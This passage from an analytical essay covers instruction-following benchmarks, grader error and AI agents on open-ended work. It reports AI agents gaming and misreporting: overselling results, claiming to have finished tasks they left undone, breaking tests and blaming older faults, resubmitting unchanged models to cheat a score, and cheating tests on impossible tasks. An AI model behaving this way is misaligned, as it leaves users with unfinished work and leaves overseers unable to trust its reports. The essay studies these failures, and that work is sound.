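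Qi and colleagues ran a control that helps to measure this. They padded the mathematics problems until they were as long as the versions with constraints, without changing their meaning:

| Model | Kept with a longer prompt | Kept with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% |
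| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% |

For every model except GLM-Z1-32B, the loss from lengthening is roughly half the loss with constraints, or more, though the paper calls it negligible. Constraints still seem to cause about 3 to 8 percentage points of extra failures in mathematics. The paper has no control for lengthening in programming or multi-hop questions, where the losses were much larger, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4.1 mini's result the constraints explain.

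Some failures are also less serious than they sound. One programming task specified a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and an added constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the word in the function's name and failed. It did break an explicit instruction, since it could have used the word in a variable name instead, but its logic for comparing intervals was correct.

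The printed example of Claude failing shows a real mistake. Claude had to add up the crabs belonging to three people, under constraints that included writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". It correctly worked out that they had 40, 36 and 46, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. It then checked how the three numbers related to each other and declared the calculation correct.

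### When the constraint check misses the loss

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues required answers to mathematics problems to include between 1 and 16 keywords. On average, the eight models met more than 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. A developer who rewarded keywords alone would miss most of the drop in accuracy. The drop grew quickly over the first five keywords and then levelled off.

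Qi and colleagues also told the models to prioritize a correct solution over the constraints, but this made little difference for most models. So even when the user states which goal matters more, the other can still interfere with it.

When a single hard constraint, on length or keywords, was added to a task, the smaller models on average still solved 77% of the tasks they had solved without it. With a soft constraint, on style, method or structure, they still solved 82% to 85%. These figures don't show which kind of constraint is easier to follow, because they measure whether the model solved the task, not whether it met the constraint.

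To look for a cause, the researchers compared attention in successful and failed answers to the mathematics problems. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that received half the model's attention and calculated how over-represented the constraints were in it. The model attended more to the constraints in failed answers, and the gap widened towards the end. This may mean that constraints cause failures by drawing attention away from the problem. It could equally be a symptom, if a model that has already gone wrong then attends less to the problem and more to the constraints.

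A model can also get a high SustainScore by ignoring the constraints, since they then do little to hinder its problem solving. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, kept 95.8% of its mathematics results, compared with 92.8% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family. But it scored only 52.8% on IFEval, compared with the other model's 87.4%. Another reinforcement-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-14B, kept 92.1% while scoring 83.6% on IFEval, so ignoring constraints isn't the only way to do well. Reporting constraint satisfaction alongside every SustainScore would help distinguish these cases.

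SustainScore is useful because it measures a conflict within a single answer, similar to the displacement that some training experiments found. It doesn't show that training on constraints caused the conflict, since a model without that training might be just as easy to distract. Its tasks also have answers that a program can check, so it provides little evidence about how models handle vague requests.

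### Requirements that users leave unstated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing vague instructions in *What Prompts Don't Say*, which tested requirements that matter to a request but don't appear in it. Someone who asks for a seven-day trip to China in July may expect a reminder about visas and a warning about the weather, but a model that mentions neither has still followed the instruction as written.

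The researchers studied travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected possible requirements from existing prompts, a model's suggestions and errors in other models' answers. Three people reviewed the lists, and the researchers kept 20 requirements per task that at least one reviewer considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20. Code or a model judge checked the responses against all 20, and the judges' results matched human checks about 96% of the time.

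When a requirement was unstated, the average success rate fell by 22.6%. Even so, in 41.1% of cases models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate varied a lot by type:

| Unstated requirement | Cases in which models reliably met it |
|---|---|
| Format, such as a summary at the beginning | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| All types | 41.1% |
| Conditional, such as a weather warning | 22.9% |

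Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on format because nearly every task has those requirements, so developers have built them in through instruction tuning. This is roughly what one would expect if graders reward tidy answers. Another, simpler reason is that starting with a summary suits almost any answer, whereas a weather warning is useful only for some trips, and the model has to recognise which ones. The split between format and conditional requirements also differs from the one between hard and soft constraints, because an opening summary is a format requirement but code can't easily check whether it is good.

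Models' habits of meeting unstated requirements weren't very stable. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to write easy-to-skim answers when the prompt didn't ask for them. Across six versions of GPT-4o and Llama, large losses were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Yang and colleagues think updates improve instruction-following but also change a model's default behaviour. A user who relied on a default would have no obvious way to know it had gone.

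Stating every requirement in the prompt only partly solves the problem. When the prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted, but models met others less often for no obvious reason. Llama, for example, became much less likely to mention transport options.

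A good response to an incomplete request may instead be a question. Related work cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that conversational models hedge, refuse or ask for clarification. If a model only asked about the traveller's nationality, Yang and colleagues' check would mark the visa reminder as missing.

Defaults can also be too strong. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against what they usually learn in training, such as a request to write code without comments. Like the requests for deliberately wrong answers discussed earlier, these instructions require a model to abandon a habit when a user clearly wants something else.

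It is somewhat unclear what a failure means in the study by Yang and colleagues, because a requirement counted if just one of three reviewers supported it, and real travellers might disagree about it too. Omitting a visa reminder is probably a mistake, but explaining code without an analogy may just be a different choice. The problem was more extreme in the medical rubrics that demanded the phrase "ligament laxity".

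### Why a lower soft score doesn't mean less effort

Suppose a model meets 90% of the hard constraints in a benchmark and 70% of the soft ones. Less effort on the soft constraints is only one of at least three possible explanations for the gap.

One factor is difficulty, which varies widely among both checkable and soft constraints. The Tulu model met nearly all of IFEval's format constraints but scored 7% on IFBench's word constraints, presumably because the word constraints are harder. Among soft constraints, writing a polite letter is easy for a current model, but writing a funny one isn't.

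The other is error in the grading. If a model truly meets a constraint with probability p, its measured score is

p × a + (1 − p) × f

where a is the share of good responses the grader accepts and f is the share of bad ones it lets through. With perfect grading, a model that succeeds 80% of the time scores 80%. A strict judge that accepts 80% of good responses and 10% of bad ones would give it 66%. A lenient judge that accepts 95% of good responses and half the bad ones would give it 86%.

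Lenient judges are the bigger problem here, because they can hide a real decline. When Qwen3-32B judged all the soft constraints together, it passed about 79% of failing responses. If it also passed 95% of good ones, a model whose true success rate fell from 80% to 60% would see its score fall only from 92% to 89%. Equal scores on hard and soft constraints therefore don't prove equal effort either.

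Yang and colleagues avoid much of this by comparing each requirement with itself, stated and unstated, and checking it the same way both times. The drop therefore can't come simply from one requirement being harder or its judge being stricter. But the drop still doesn't measure effort. A model that never mentions visas may have failed to infer that the user would want it to, which is a failure to understand the request rather than to pursue it.

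To distinguish weaker pursuit from lack of knowledge, researchers would need to know what the model can do when asked directly. With the lease, they could first ask about each clause individually ("Could clause 14 cost me money?"), then ask for a complete list of the costly clauses and have a property lawyer grade it. If the model recognised obvious and well-hidden clauses equally well when asked directly, but left more of the hidden ones off its list, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation. The pattern would be better evidence of weaker pursuit where an ordinary rater can't check, although the model might also be bad at searching long documents. Comparing versions of the model from before and after training with ordinary raters would help rule that out.

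## Open-ended work in real use

Most benchmark prompts take a model a few minutes at most, but users also give models jobs that last hours or days, such as rebuilding part of a program or doing a research project. The model does these jobs as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, including when to stop. The user often has little to judge the work by except the agent's own account.

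Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, like some vague instructions, are still easy to grade, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. One example is the vague and unverifiable request to judge what safety tests imply about how an AI system will behave in situations too dangerous to try out.

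Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind mostly the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which a reviewer would catch 80, and training removes nine-tenths of those 80. That leaves 28 errors, of which the reviewer would catch only 8. The reports are much better, but a clean review is now weaker evidence that they are right.

### Greenblatt's account

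Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described his experience with open-ended work in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He reports that the agents oversell their results, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mainly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check, and the parts an agent skips tend to be the trickier ones.

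In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks, and to make those tasks interruptible. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't make the tasks interruptible, and it did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

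Greenblatt tried several remedies. One stopped the agent from exiting until it printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist, but it sometimes printed the statement without having done so. This remedy had the same weakness as the checks it was meant to supplement, because a program can detect the statement but can't tell whether the work was thorough. Having a second AI system review the work helped more, although misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer too. Greenblatt estimates that measures tailored to his own problems resolved about 80% of one fault and 50% of a related one.

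Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it is a jumble of habits that did well in training, and doesn't think it amounts to a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. He mainly suspects reinforcement learning on tasks that graders couldn't check properly, which would make the pattern surface compliance. He also finds that agents barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks, and thinks this has partly separate causes.

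This is one expert's experience, and he doesn't offer it as a measurement. He often runs agents without supervision on jobs near the limit of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this. He says that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem comes from a lack of ability. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

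### Replies to Greenblatt

Several commenters on the post had seen the same faults. One said that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then blamed the failure on an older problem, without checking. Another quoted a Harvard physicist who found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make his plots match.

An employee of an AI company, who sometimes describes current models as fairly well aligned, didn't dispute the observations but objected that the post gave too little weight to worse behaviour that hasn't appeared. He thinks current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and will generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they usually admit them. He had also heard that overselling was less bad in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one commenter noted that Anthropic claimed improvements on many of the behaviours the post described when it released Opus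 4.7.

Some commenters explained the behaviour differently. One found that it clustered around setbacks, as though the model had given up, and that encouragement, such as describing a newly discovered bug as progress, worked surprisingly well. Another compared it to life in large organisations, where people also gain by appearing more competent than they are. A third thought that many of the complaints were as much about ability as about alignment. Readers can't tell from the comments how common the faults are, since people who have had similar trouble are more likely to reply to the post.

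### Code that passes its tests

The evidence from software is firmer, because experts can review the same work that a program has graded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has done this twice.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but staff estimated that these would still take a person 26 minutes on average to fix. The original developers needed 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.

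All four had too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Three also had problems with formatting or similar details, many of which a program can check easily. Many of the faults were therefore in things that code can grade but these particular tests didn't.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The models wrote them for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade fixes to real software problems. Most of the changes had passed those tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each one.

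The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, while others were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

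METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the faults, much as stating the requirement helped in the tests of unstated requirements. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

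The study also gives little support to displacement, in which training on checkable work makes models worse at other work. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Across the five models, maintainers' approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference shrinks and becomes statistically insignificant when METR includes only models that led the field when they came out. At most, the slower rise fits the milder possibility that models get less practice with quality than with passing tests.

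### Research with and without a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 used Claude Opus 4.8 for different kinds of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to raise a score in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, while Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked them to answer a question in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
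|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise scores on three to five benchmarks | Answer a research question in a conference paper |
| Feedback | A score for each method | Reviews by AI systems |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per problem | One project per question |
| Final judge | An unseen benchmark and automated audits | Researchers who had studied the same question |
| Result | Improvement on all ten problems | Both papers rejected |

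Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, chose ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, devising and testing training methods and sharing the results. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. This guards against sacrificing one goal for another.

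The best-scoring method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models and nearly always helped in automated audits that tested the models in simulated conversations. On all seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of many noisy measurements.

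Agents can also exploit a score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result. They excluded the cheating from their reported methods. To check that training hadn't harmed general ability, they used tests of knowledge and mathematics together with IFEval, which covers only constraints that code can check. A method that made a model worse at following vague requests could have passed all three.

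Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed technical problems and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial ideas were reasonable, but the agents had dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal activity, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method existed.

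The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't rethink their approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the results contradicted them, and one reviewer complained of too much hedging. That differs from Greenblatt's experience, although the agents did present weak negative results as important findings.

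Measurability probably explains a good deal of the contrast, but partly for reasons unrelated to how Opus 4.8 learned to follow instructions. A score lets an agent discard a bad idea within the hour, and it lets researchers pick the best of 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues had already done much of the loosely defined work by deciding which faults mattered and validating the benchmarks. Beating an untrained model is also easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. Hiding the scores from the agents until the end would help show how much the feedback contributed.

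Measurability also doesn't explain every fault in the papers, since both exceeded an explicit nine-page limit that any program could have checked. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions over a long project. A later run with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults. However, the study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which may have affected the study's design.

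### Why field reports can't identify the cause

Limited ability accounts for some of these failures. Faults are more common on the hardest tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues got worse papers in trial runs with the model's reasoning turned off. Limited ability is a less obvious explanation when an agent admits to a fault as soon as someone asks. Greenblatt had one agent build a set of multi-step questions, and the wording of the questions gave away an intermediate answer. The agent showed him a neat sample without comment, then identified the flaw immediately when he asked if there were any issues.

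But asking the question gives the agent a hint. On another occasion, a request to look for issues led a model to keep asking Greenblatt where the problem was, though there wasn't one. To find out whether agents already know their work is incomplete, researchers would have to ask the same question about finished and unfinished jobs and compare the answers.

Impossible tasks help to separate failing from misreporting, because an honest agent can still say that it failed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Being unable to solve a task doesn't explain why a model would try to cheat or claim success, unless it also failed to recognise that the task was impossible.

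Unclear requests may be another cause. They probably explain some of the changes that maintainers rejected, since an agent may not know a project's unwritten standards. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.5 leave work unfinished mostly on large, loosely specified tasks. But his plan for converting the program was fairly clear, and some agents stopped early despite direct instructions to be thorough.

If training rewarded work for looking good, that would explain why agents skip the parts that are hard to check and then write a confident summary. Small models learn to falsely claim compliance when a judge rewards it, so this can happen. Greenblatt infers this from behaviour, though, and has no record of how Anthropic graded its models. He also suggests simpler explanations, such as that training penalised long answers or that agents failed when they ran out of room for text. Either would reward finishing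 early even if the grader could judge the work perfectly.

Kirgis and colleagues also saw early stopping. Both of their main agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline. They attribute this to a poor sense of how much an agent can do in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, used up its budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Greenblatt and Kirgis's team describe similar behaviour in Claude but explain it differently, and the behaviour alone doesn't show whose explanation is right.

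In ordinary use, the possible causes occur together. A research project is usually harder than a small bug fix, less clearly specified and more difficult to grade, so all three explanations predict that agents will do worse at it. Users also learn about a failure only if somebody checks. A tenant who trusts an incomplete list of costly lease clauses will count it as a success, at least until a missing clause costs them money. Users can reword a request or switch to another model, but only someone who controls the training can change the grading while keeping the model, the task and the wording fixed.
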